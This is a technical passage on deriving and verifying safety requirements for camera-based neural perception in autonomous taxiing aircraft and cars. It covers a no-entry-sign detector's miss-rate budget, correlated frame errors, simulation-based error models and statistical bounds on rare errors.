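Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, made a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle ahead for random periods. They varied the share of time without a detection and the length of the gaps, and found that the length of the gaps had much more effect on collisions. Above a detection rate of about 75%, raising the rate further brought no improvement, and the car could avoid a collision even at low rates if the gaps were short. However, brief errors could still be harmful when a pedestrian crossed the road, because frequent losses of tracking prevented the car from estimating the pedestrian's speed, and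 it failed to brake.

### What a component report must include

Aviation already separates errors by how quickly they change. The US rules for microwave landing systems, in eCFR's *§ 171.303 Definitions*, derive two quantities from the same record of guidance error. Path following error is the part that could displace the aircraft from its course. It consists of the mean error and the slow fluctuations. For sideways guidance, these are the fluctuations that pass a low-pass filter with a corner frequency of 0.5 radians per second, or one cycle in about 13 seconds. Control motion noise is the faster part, which moves the aircraft's controls and affects its attitude. In the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's definition, it "does not cause aircraft displacement from the desired course".

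A report on a taxiing network could use the same division, with the filter matched to the response of that network's steering loop. With steps of 0.33 seconds, the one-line model has a corner frequency of about 0.3 radians per second. The division must include bias, which some error models omit. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) covers only missed detections and noise, but *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also covers bounded bias.

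Besides the mean error, the system calculation needs these statistics:

| Statistic | Why the calculation needs it |
|---|---|
| Signed mean error for each range of offset and heading, and each lighting and surface condition | Opposite biases cancel in an overall mean |
| Variance within runs and variance between runs | The loop averages out much of the first and none of the second |
| Correlation of errors over time, with its uncertainty | It sets the spread of the offset |
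| Length of the periods during which the error stays on one side or above a given size | A single correlation figure can miss rare, long episodes |
| Heading-estimate errors, and their correlation with offset-estimate errors | Both kinds of error steer the aircraft, and one cause can produce both |
| Delay between image and steering command | Delay can destabilise the loop even when the estimates are correct |

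Measuring the period lengths requires a rule for which errors count. *LSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) ignores a sideways error in lane detection unless it persists for at least the distance the car travels during its processing delay. This rule removes isolated outliers, but it would also ignore a series of short errors to the same side, which together can move the vehicle as far as one long error.

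Engineers can get the means and histograms of the errors from a test set of unrelated still images, but not how the errors change over time. To measure that, they have to record the errors in sequence from a moving aircraft, preferably one that the network is steering, because a human pilot would rarely stray far from the centreline.

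## Deriving a component requirement from a system safety target

A developer with a system safety target still needs to give the people who train the network a maximum error rate. Pai, who works for a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center, derives such a figure for an aircraft emergency braking system that detects no-entry signs at airports. Parts of this work have informed a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that has been drafting guidelines for machine learning in aviation. In August 2025, the two organisations were aiming to publish the guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

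Detecting signs is simpler than steering by camera. The network outputs yes or no for each camera image, so its errors have no size. It also does not steer the aircraft, so a missed sign does not affect the next image.

### The network's share of the target

The network checks each frame from a forward-facing camera for a no-entry sign. A fixed rule then combines the answers from several frames. If the rule confirms a sign, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai's analysis covers only the alert. A missing alert is rated minor, which sets a target of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

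Pai divides this target among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the failures that could cause it. Here the unwanted event is a malfunction of the alert, and its causes include a fault in the cockpit warning system, other hardware failures, and a wrong answer from the sign detector. The system has no backup channel, so any one of these is enough to cause the malfunction. For small probabilities, the chance of the malfunction is roughly the sum of the chances of its causes, so the developer can give each cause a share of the target. Fault trees conventionally contain only hardware failures, and engineers disagree about whether software can have a failure probability.

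The shares come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which assesses an earlier version of the system. Its fault tree counted a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this, because the system can be fully available and still miss a sign, but keeps the allowance of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight for the sign detector. The example assumes an average of two no-entry signs per flight, so the allowance per sign is $2 \times 10^{-4}$, or one missed sign in 5,000.

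Pai gives this figure both per flight and per taxi operation. The halving makes sense only if the figure is per sign, so "per taxi operation" is correct if the aircraft passes one sign in each taxi. An aircraft that passes three signs in one taxi has up to three times the chance of a missing alert.

Pai also mentions an average flight time of four hours when explaining the halving, but does not show how it enters the calculation. If the $4 \times 10^{-4}$ came from multiplying an hourly allowance of $10^{-4}$ by four, the allowance for each sign would depend on the length of the flight. For a one-hour flight with two signs, it would be $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

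### Six detections in twelve frames

The system must detect a sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. Pai's example has a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² and a detection distance of at most 85 m. At top speed, the aircraft covers 46 m while the pilot reacts and 20 m while braking. That leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The system uses 12 frames, so this rough calculation implies a rate of about ten frames per second.

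The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 frames, in any order. Engineers call this a K-of-N rule. The system therefore fails to give an alert if the network misses the sign in 7 or more frames. Let $p$ be the probability of a miss in one frame and $M$ the number of misses. If the frames are independent, $M$ has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{no alert}) = \Pr(M \ge 7) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

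The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ frames the network misses, and the other two factors give the probability of each choice. For a miss rate of 10%, there are 792 ways to miss exactly seven frames, each with probability $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$, for a combined probability of $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Adding the terms for eight to twelve misses brings the total to $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the target, so a network that misses one frame in ten could support an alert that fails for one sign in 20,000.

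The highest true miss rate that meets the target is 12.4%, so Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing.

The tolerable rate depends heavily on how many detections the rule requires. Solving the formula for five detections gives a highest miss rate of about 17%, and for seven about 8%. (Pai reads slightly higher values, 17.7% and 8.7%, from a graph.)

Dmitriev and colleagues required five detections and allowed the network to miss 19% of frames. The binomial formula gives their design a failure probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign, twice the target. According to Pai, they calculated the 19% with a Poisson distribution, though they acknowledged that a binomial one is more precise. A Poisson distribution sets no maximum on the number of misses, but 12 frames can contain at most 12. Most of the difference between the two designs' allowed miss rates comes from the number of detections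 required. With five detections, the binomial formula would lower the limit from 19% to about 17%, and requiring a sixth lowers it further to 12.4%.

### How many test images

To check the miss rate, a developer needs enough test images to tell 10% from 12.4%. Pai calculates the number with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average, whatever the shape of the distribution. For the two to differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, the number of samples $\eta$ must satisfy

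$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and $\delta$ to 0.001. The result is 26,393 independent samples.

If the network misses the sign in at most 10% of these images, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the true miss rate is at most 11.2%. For a miss rate of 11.2%, the binomial formula gives about $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, half the target. The sample size is conservative; Pai notes that a normal approximation would require fewer samples, and for a miss rate near 10% it requires about 6,800.

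However, the calculation covers only the average miss rate over single images, not how often seven misses occur in the same approach to a sign. It also requires the images to be independent and to represent the conditions of use. Frames from the same approach are not independent, and at 12 frames per approach, 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. If detections within an approach tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of samples is closer to 2,200.

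*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much this choice of unit can matter. Patel and Jung used laser-scanner recordings from two public driving datasets to test whether a car detector's error limits still held when the distance, weather or dataset changed. Of their 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as an independent sample, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording as one sample. One of the datasets had 6,019 validation frames but only 150 recordings. Its consecutive frames were half a second apart and showed the same objects from nearly the same position. The frames in the sign example are about five times closer together in time.

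### When frames fail together

All 12 frames show the same sign in the same light, from roughly 85 m down to 66 m away. A faded sign, low sun behind it or a parked truck in front of it would affect most or all of the frames. In the following table, the miss rate stays at 10% and only how the misses occur changes.

| Pattern of misses | Probability of no alert | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
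| Independent frames | 0.005% | a quarter |
| Frames succeed or fail in consecutive pairs | 0.13% | 6 times |
| A miss follows a miss 55% of the time and a detection 5% of the time | 1.5% | 76 times |
| All 12 frames succeed or fail together | 10% | 500 times |

All of these error patterns meet Pai's limit of 10% per frame, but only the one with independent frames meets the target. Even the mild dependence in the second row exceeds it. Correlation matters here, as in a steering loop, because the system relies on later images to make up for earlier errors.

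Perhaps the frames are independent on most approaches and succeed or fail together on a small fraction $f$ of them. If the miss rate is 10% on both kinds of approach, the target requires

$$0.1\,f + 5.0 \times 10^{-5}\,(1-f) \;\le\; 2 \times 10^{-4},$$

so $f$ must be below about 0.15%, or one approach in 670. The limit is ten times stricter for approaches on which the network is certain to miss every frame. These must make up less than 0.015% of the total, or about one in 6,700.

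A test on single images is very unlikely to reveal such a small group. Adding the group to a network whose errors are otherwise independent would raise the miss rate from 10% to 10.01%, while Pai's sample size allows an error of 1.2 percentage points. A network could therefore pass the image test and still fail to meet the safety target because of a few badly placed signs.

Misses can also be independent within each condition but not overall. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches and raises the miss rate to 60%, while the rate on the rest is 9.5%. The average is still 10%. But the network misses at least seven frames on two-thirds of the approaches with glare, so glare alone makes the alert fail on 0.67% of all approaches, which is 33 times the target.

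One remedy is to set a separate requirement for each condition. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do this in *The missing link*, a template for arguing that a driving system's perception is safe. They begin with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash, such as failing to see an oncoming car for several frames before a left turn. They then limit the rate of these sequences in each condition that affects perception, taking account of how often the condition occurs, and finally derive limits for single frames. They consider it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame once the weather is fixed, but they do not extend this to errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which recur in every frame.

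Recordings from real traffic show why it matters whether a detector's misses are independent. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a car that a detector followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, a tracking program should give the car only an 11% chance of still being there after three misses in a row. When the researchers instead allowed objects to become temporarily undetectable, that chance was 87.5%. This change improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

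### Does the requirement guarantee the target?

Pai accepts that consecutive frames are correlated, but replies that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements. The developer must verify them on real, correlated sequences, without assuming independence. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. On this view, a network with systematic errors will meet the target if it meets the requirements.

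The second argument fails for the single-frame requirement. A network that misses every frame of one sign in ten, and no other frames, has a miss rate of exactly 10% and gives no alert for one sign in ten.

The worst case for a given miss rate is worse still. The average number of misses in 12 frames is $12p$, and every failed alert uses up at least seven of them. Therefore, whatever the dependence between frames,

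$$\Pr(\text{no alert}) \;\le\; \frac{12\,p}{7}.$$

For a miss rate of 10%, the bound is 17%, and a network reaches it if every approach with any misses has exactly seven. To guarantee the target without evidence about the dependence between misses, the miss rate must be below 0.012%, about a thousandth of 12.4%.

A miss rate below 12.4% is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed a sign in every second frame would have a miss rate of 50% and still give an alert every time. Real misses tend to cluster, so the figure is still useful for rejecting a poor network before the developer has collected many sequences.

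Pai's point about verification is sound, but the guarantee must therefore come from a different requirement. The first requirement listed for the sign detector is the target itself, a probability of missing a sign below $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. If a developer demonstrates this on representative sequences, the detector has met its target whatever its miss rate per frame. Showing only that the detector meets the 10% limit does not prove that it meets the target.

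To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the developer needs about 15,000 independent approaches without one missing alert. Repeated approaches to the same sign on the same afternoon would provide little more evidence than a single approach. A developer who can't collect that many independent approaches could combine a limit on the miss rate in each condition with evidence about how misses cluster, but would then have to justify the model used to combine them.

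Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7% of the frames in a 12-frame sequence, which is the mean plus one standard deviation under the binomial model. This allows two misses, because three would be 25%. If the limit applied to every sequence, it would rule out the clusters that cause failures. But a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 10% would exceed the limit on 11% of approaches, so it can't serve as a strict limit for each sequence. If it applied only to the average over many sequences, it would again not restrict clusters.

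### False alarms and numerical outputs

The sign detector can also malfunction by confirming a sign that is not there. In Pai's fault tree, these false alarms share the allowance of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ with missed signs, but the derivation assigns all of it to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be, and leaves false alarms to future work. Giving false alarms half the allowance would lower the highest tolerable miss rate from 12.4% to about 11.1%. Because that limit is closer to 10%, the same Hoeffding calculation would require about 120,000 samples.

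Requiring detections in half the frames may not be enough, because the system has far more opportunities for a false alarm than for a missed sign. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of frames without one, independently in each frame. The chance of at least six false detections in 12 frames is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. But at ten frames a second, a 10-minute taxi contains 500 separate groups of 12 frames, so the system would produce between five and six false alarms per 1,000 taxis, nearly 30 times the whole allowance. Requiring only five detections would make a false alarm in each group about 17 times as likely. The rule that Dmitriev and colleagues chose therefore tolerates more missed signs but fewer false detections.

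Pai also leaves regression to future work. Regression estimates a number, such as the lateral offset, instead of choosing between categories. Other work connecting performance measures to safety also began with yes-or-no outputs. Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025), in *AI Safety*, connect a two-category classifier's performance measures to its possible failures, as EASA asks developers to do in its guidance.

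*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, extends the approach to regression. It proposes measuring the exceedance rate, the share of estimates whose error is larger than a safety threshold. Over the whole test set, this rate must be at most 10% for functions whose failure would have minor effects and 5% for those whose failure would have major effects, each less the same margin for poorer performance in use. In conditions where the network performs worst, the limits rise to 15% and 7.5%.

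Separate limits for difficult conditions, such as low light, prevent a good average from hiding a very poor result in one of them. But Dalla Corte chose these percentages as ambitious and achievable values and did not derive them from a probability per flight hour. For a major failure condition, the limit allows an error rate of almost 5%, while the system target is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. The thesis relies on monitoring, fallback functions and human oversight to make up the difference, and leaves conversion to failures per flight hour for future work.

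The exceedance rate represents a failure probability only if every error above the threshold causes a failure. In a steering loop, not every such error does, because the effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A K-of-N rule for large errors would not solve this, because each error changes the aircraft's position and therefore the images and errors that follow. Before setting a limit on the network's errors, the developer has to find out which sequences of errors the steering loop can tolerate.

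## Using simulation to find which errors the system can tolerate

No simple formula gives the tolerable errors for a real aircraft, because heading, steering limits and delays all affect how far an error moves it. A developer can instead find them by experiment, replacing the camera and network in a simulation of the aircraft with an artificial source of errors that has adjustable settings. The developer then runs the simulated taxi many times at each setting. The system can tolerate the errors produced at settings where few enough runs breach the safety limit.

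### An adjustable source of errors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, call this source a perception error model. At each step it takes the true state from the simulator, adds an error and passes the result to the controller, so there is no need to simulate the camera or its images. They fitted such models to a public driving dataset and used them to compare simulated cars with a camera, a laser scanner or both. The framework in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) can insert six types of false perception at the same point, whichever sensor or network the vehicle uses. Other researchers keep the network and replace the camera with a second network that generates images, as in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

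The results depend heavily on the error model's settings. Suppose that in the one-line steering model, which gives exact answers, the aircraft may be outside the 2 m limit with a probability of at most $10^{-5}$ at any one instant. With $k = 0.1$, the largest tolerable standard deviation of the error is 1.97 m if the errors are independent, 1.22 m if their correlation is 0.5, 0.64 m if it is 0.9, and 0.45 m if the error is constant within a run. A developer whose error model drew an independent error at every step would therefore allow a standard deviation of up to 1.97 m. A network whose errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 m and a correlation of 0.9 would meet that requirement, but the aircraft would be more than 2 m from the centreline 6% of the time.

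An error model for taxiing needs settings for at least the bias, spread and persistence of the errors, and preferably for how these change with offset and lighting. Trying ten values for each of five settings gives 100,000 combinations, each of which needs many simulation runs.

### Searching the settings

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, developed a search that needs far fewer runs than testing every combination equally. Let $\eta$ be the settings and $P_{\text{fail}}(\eta)$ the probability that a run with those settings breaks the safety rule. The search looks for the safe set

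$$I = \{\eta : P_{\text{fail}}(\eta) < \gamma\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per run.

Katz and colleagues tried the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor must keep upright using camera-based estimates of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. A run fails if the pendulum tilts by 45 degrees or more, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The error model has two settings, which are the standard deviations of the errors in these estimates. To find the correct answer, they tried 21 values of each setting and ran 10,000 simulations for each of the 441 combinations, 4.41 million in all.

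The search chooses one run at a time. After $p$ successes and $q$ failures at a combination, it models the failure probability with a beta distribution with parameters $1+q$ and $1+p$, which is flat before the first run and narrows as results come in. It accepts the combination as safe once at least 95% of the distribution lies below $\gamma$. For the next run, it favours combinations that are probably safe or have had few runs.

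Each result also counts, with less weight, towards neighbouring combinations, because slightly larger errors usually have only slightly worse effects. Ten successes at one combination might count as six at the next. If this weight is too high, unsafe combinations near the boundary look safe. Katz and colleagues therefore estimate the weight from the results, separately for each combination, so that it is lower where the failure probability changes quickly.

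Even with a fixed discount, the search found most of the pendulum's safe combinations in 500 runs, about 0.01% of the number in the full grid. After 2,000 runs it had wrongly accepted two unsafe combinations.

Katz and colleagues then applied the method to a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can avoid them. Two settings describe how the chance of detection falls with distance, and a third gives the camera's field of view. Testing the full grid of settings took 35 million simulated encounters. In both problems, the search with estimated discounts was the most efficient method they compared, and at least 95% of the combinations it accepted were safe. They also ran 200 encounters with actual detection networks and with simplified models of them. The simplified models led to more near-collisions because Katz and colleagues had deliberately made them pessimistic, but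 the trends in safety were the same.

The target in the aircraft problem was a near-collision in fewer than 30% of encounters, and the pendulum's target was 10%. Aviation targets are far stricter, so they need many more runs. Under the acceptance rule, a combination with no failures and no information from neighbouring combinations needs 28 runs for a target of 10% and about 300,000 for a target of $10^{-5}$. Neighbouring combinations are also less informative at low probabilities, because a small change in the error can change the probability several-fold. In the one-line model with independent errors, raising the standard deviation from 2.0 m to 2.2 m makes a breach at one instant more than five times as likely.

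### Training on the errors that matter

The same kind of simulation can show which individual errors do the most harm. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), noise in one variable caused a simulated agent to fail in 43 of 240 episodes. An episode's outcome depended on whether the noise changed the agent's choice of goal at a few decision points. The total prediction error did not reflect this.

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) define a risk function $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ as the expected future penalty for making error $\epsilon$ in state $s$, if all later errors come from an assumed error model. They calculate it by working backwards from the penalties of later states. Because the assumed error model may be wrong, they can also average over only the worst futures.

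The sign of an error can matter as much as its size. Suppose a taxiing aircraft is 1.5 m to the right of the centreline. In the one-line model, an error of +1 m makes the controller move it 25 cm back towards the centreline, while an error of −1 m makes the controller move it only 5 cm. Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally. Corso and colleagues add the risk to the usual training penalty $\mathcal{L}$:

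$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\rho(s,\epsilon),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the risk. The network still learns to make small errors, but when it can't avoid an error, it learns to prefer the safer direction.

They also use the risk function to choose training images. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0),$$

the difference in risk between the worst possible error and no error. A state in which a crash is already inevitable has a high risk but a low weight, because a correct estimate would not help. For collision avoidance, the highest weights go to states in which the aircraft has just enough time to escape if it detects the other one.

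Corso and colleagues tested the resulting networks on 1,000 simulated encounters in which two aircraft would come within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically of each other if neither took avoiding action. Compared with ordinary training, the new penalty alone reduced these near-collisions slightly, choosing the training images by weight reduced them by 33%, and using both methods reduced them by 37%.

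Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) pursue the same aim in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They reward the network during training for how well the whole system meets its safety rules. Their networks also made the simulated system safer than conventionally trained networks did.

Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee. It also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the present state, which they note rules out perception systems that filter their estimates over time. The assumption is also a problem if the state omits glare or worn paint, because the risk function then treats a lasting error as a series of unrelated ones. The risk function is specific to one controller, so a developer who changes the steering has to recalculate it.

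### Searching for failures with the real network in the loop

A developer who already has a network can leave it in the loop and search for conditions in which the system fails, which engineers call falsification. Fremont and colleagues did this in the TaxiNet trials, where the flight simulator rendered the camera images. They varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, six types of cloud, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft started anywhere along 2,000 m of runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction.

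Besides the aircraft's shadow and the runway crossing, dim early-morning light caused consistent failures. The effect of cloud depended on the time of day, so testing it at only one time would have been misleading. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under cloud, which hid the shadow.

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on the same number of images as the original, taken from the simulated conditions.

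| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample with extra images from around the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Spreading the sample evenly hardly changed how often the aircraft met the 1.5 m requirement, but the aircraft left the runway about one-sixth as often as with the random sample. A developer who tracked only the requirement would have missed most of that improvement.

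Adding images of known failures did not always help. The network with extra images from the crossing did better there but worse over the rest of the runway than the other two retrained networks. The researchers also continued training the network trained on the random sample, using 20% more images. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were general, but fell to 73% when they all came from the crossing. A retrained network therefore needs the full set of tests again, including those the old one passed.

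These percentages are not failure rates for real taxiing, because it rained in a third of the runs and many runs started at offsets and angles that a taxiing aircraft would rarely reach. To estimate an operational rate, a developer would have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service. A search that steers towards failures finds them efficiently, but it distorts the percentages even more, so the share of runs that fail does not measure how common failures are. After about 1,200 runs, one search method was placing 79% of its starts between 1,400 m and 1,600 m along the runway, around the crossing.

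A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence. Even 4,000 random runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,300 for the simulated mix of conditions.

### When perception is not the weakest part

TaxiNet's failures disappeared when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, so the network was the part to improve. In other systems, a stricter requirement on perception may achieve little. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) examine this for a self-driving car in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. In their model, the car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is fast or slow, at an intersection or between two, and braking for a hazard or not. The model does not include images or the sizes of errors. They estimated how often the car moves between states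 from recordings of human drivers, then numerically calculated the probability of an accident over periods of up to 9,100 hours.

In this model, an accident can start when perception overlooks a hazard, or when the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, fails even though perception detected the hazard in time. In ten calculations that combined both causes, Popov and colleagues varied the probability of overlooking a hazard from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and set the policy's failure rate to $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ per hour. The accident curves fell into two tight groups, one for each policy failure rate, and the team concluded that this rate dominated the risk.

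The ten calculations do not fully separate the two causes, because every calculation that used the higher policy rate also used the highest probability of overlooking a hazard. But among the calculations that used the lower policy rate, changing that probability tenfold made no visible difference.

This follows from the assumptions that the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay and that no accident can happen before it does. After a late detection, the policy fails at a rate of at most $10^{-3}$ per hour. Overlooked hazards therefore contribute at most about $10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$, which is 1% of a policy rate of $10^{-5}$.

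The two kinds of failure also have different units: perception fails with some probability per hazard, while the policy fails at some rate per hour. Hazards are frequent. In the recordings, cars driving fast between intersections began to brake about 171 times per hour. At that rate, overlooking one hazard in 10,000 would mean overlooking one about every 59 hours. If one in a hundred of these led to a crash, perception would cause about $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per hour of such driving, far more than the policy.

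The conclusion therefore depends on how often an overlooked hazard leads to a crash. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's accident rates may be impossible to measure accurately, so they vary those rates to see which ones change the result. This sensitivity analysis can show a developer which quantities to measure carefully, even when it can't give a trustworthy accident rate.

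### Whether the simulated errors match real ones

An error model uses no images, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* reports an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error model represents the key features and probabilities of the errors. The developer must still measure the network's errors on real images to see whether they fall within the safe settings.

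According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), an error model is sufficient if it makes the same error as the real network in the same state. In practice, the model receives only a few features of the state, such as an object's distance and how much of it is hidden. Suppose a detector always misses black cars, and the error model has no input for colour. The model will then miss cars of every colour at random. Its overall miss rate will be correct, but it will almost never miss the same car many times in a row.

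Researchers have compared error models with the detectors they replace. In a driving simulator, the model in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) missed objects much as the laser-scanner detector it replaced did. In *EMPERROR* (2024), Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues point out that simple models alter each object separately, so they can't reproduce duplicate detections or errors that affect a group of objects together. They trained a neural network that imitated three camera-based detectors more faithfully than earlier error models did.

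Hanselmann and colleagues searched this network's outputs for plausible but harmful errors and raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. Because the search deliberately selects harmful errors, this result shows that the planner is vulnerable but not how often it would crash. The network generates errors from the current scene and a map, without using the errors it generated a moment earlier. For a steering loop, a developer would have to make new errors depend on earlier ones or show that the scene alone accounts for how long errors last.

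Tests that run the real network in the loop, like those on TaxiNet, depend on how well the simulated images match real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated and real camera images on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and mixed reality, which combines real and virtual input, scored 0.93. *PASS* (2026) includes a simulator for airport approaches and uses small samples of real images to measure how far the simulated ones can be trusted.

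Simulated images that resemble real ones are still not enough, because nobody knows which features of an image affect a network's output (Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems*). *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators with three perception networks and found that neither realistic appearance nor matching output reliably indicated that a network was relying on the same evidence in real and synthetic images. For instance, a taxiing network might use the centreline in real images and the runway edge in simulated ones. Its outputs on the two could agree until it reached a real runway with a worn centreline, where the simulation would predict no difficulty.

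Trials with a real vehicle can reveal such differences. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a main experiment with 9,726 simulated scenarios and a limited set of tests with a physical vehicle. In the physical tests, perception deteriorated as expected from the simulations. This agreement supports using simulation to find difficult conditions, but it does not confirm the simulated failure rates.

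To correct the rates, a developer can run the same trial in simulation and in reality and measure the difference. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) explains that the best simulator is the one whose difference from reality varies least, since a constant difference is easy to subtract. A developer can instead assume a maximum difference, but the resulting bound is valid only if the assumption is correct, and a cautious assumption makes the bound looser. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) derives an upper bound on a system's failure probability from the inaccuracies of its simulated components, but its bounds were still larger than safety-related uses typically require.

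## Measuring the component's errors and bounding the rare large ones

A developer who knows which errors the steering loop can tolerate must also measure how often the network makes larger ones. The average error on a test set is a poor guide to this. Suppose the mean absolute error of the offset estimate is 0.4 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is 0.5 m and about 6 in 100,000 exceed 2 m. But a network that is exactly right on 80% of images and wrong by 2 m on the other 20% has the same mean. No network with this mean can have a larger share of errors of 2 m or more, because Markov's inequality limits the share of errors of size $x$ or more to the mean divided by $x$, here 0.4/2. A mean of 0.4 m is therefore compatible with any share from zero to 20%.

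The next image may produce a larger error than any in the test set, so the largest test error is not a safe limit. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) uses the upper tail of the error distribution to estimate how likely an error is to exceed a high threshold, and the average excess when it does. This estimate extrapolates from the tested conditions, so it cannot account for errors caused by low sun if the test set has no images with low sun.

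The system calculation requires a conditional error distribution, which gives the probability of each size of error in stated circumstances, such as 3 m left of the centreline at 2 pm in clear weather. The circumstances can be as broad as a type of weather or as narrow as a single image. For a network that outputs bands instead of distances, a confusion matrix serves the same purpose by recording how often the network outputs each band for each true band.

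### Predicting the error for each image

In their 2019 study, Asaadi and colleagues took the narrowest option, running their network on 5,600 images simulated at noon in clear and overcast weather and calculating the estimation error on each. They extracted features, the numbers that summarise an image before the network estimates the offset, from the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers. They compressed these features with principal component analysis, then used clustering to choose 600 samples for a second model that predicts the network's errors.

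The second model is a Gaussian process. It predicts an unknown value from known ones, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar. Let $\mathbf e$ be the list of known errors, $K$ the covariances among them, $\mathbf k$ their covariances with the error on a new image, and $k_0$ the variance assumed before seeing any data. The prediction for the new image is a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \mathbf k^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf e, \qquad \text{variance} = k_0 - \mathbf k^{\top} K^{-1}\mathbf k .$$

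If one image has a known error of 0.5 m and the initial standard deviation is 1 m, the model's prediction for a new image depends on the correlation between the two errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts an error of 0.45 m with a standard deviation of 0.44 m. With a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 0.05 m with a standard deviation of almost 1 m. An engineer can use the predicted distribution to calculate the chance of breaking any accuracy limit. For example, if the predicted error is 0.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the chance of an error above 1 m in either direction is 4%.

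The known errors appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. Once the engineer has fixed the covariance function, the variance depends only on how close the new image's features are to those of the samples. An image with many close neighbours therefore gets a small variance even if the errors on those neighbours differ widely. Asaadi and colleagues also warn that very different images may have similar features, and that the compression may discard features that matter.

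On unseen images from the same two environments, 68% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 91% were within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution. Asaadi and colleagues consider this reasonably accurate, which is true for typical errors, but 9% of the errors were more than two standard deviations from the mean, almost twice the 5% that the model implied. The test also provides very little information about rarer errors, because it used only a few thousand images.

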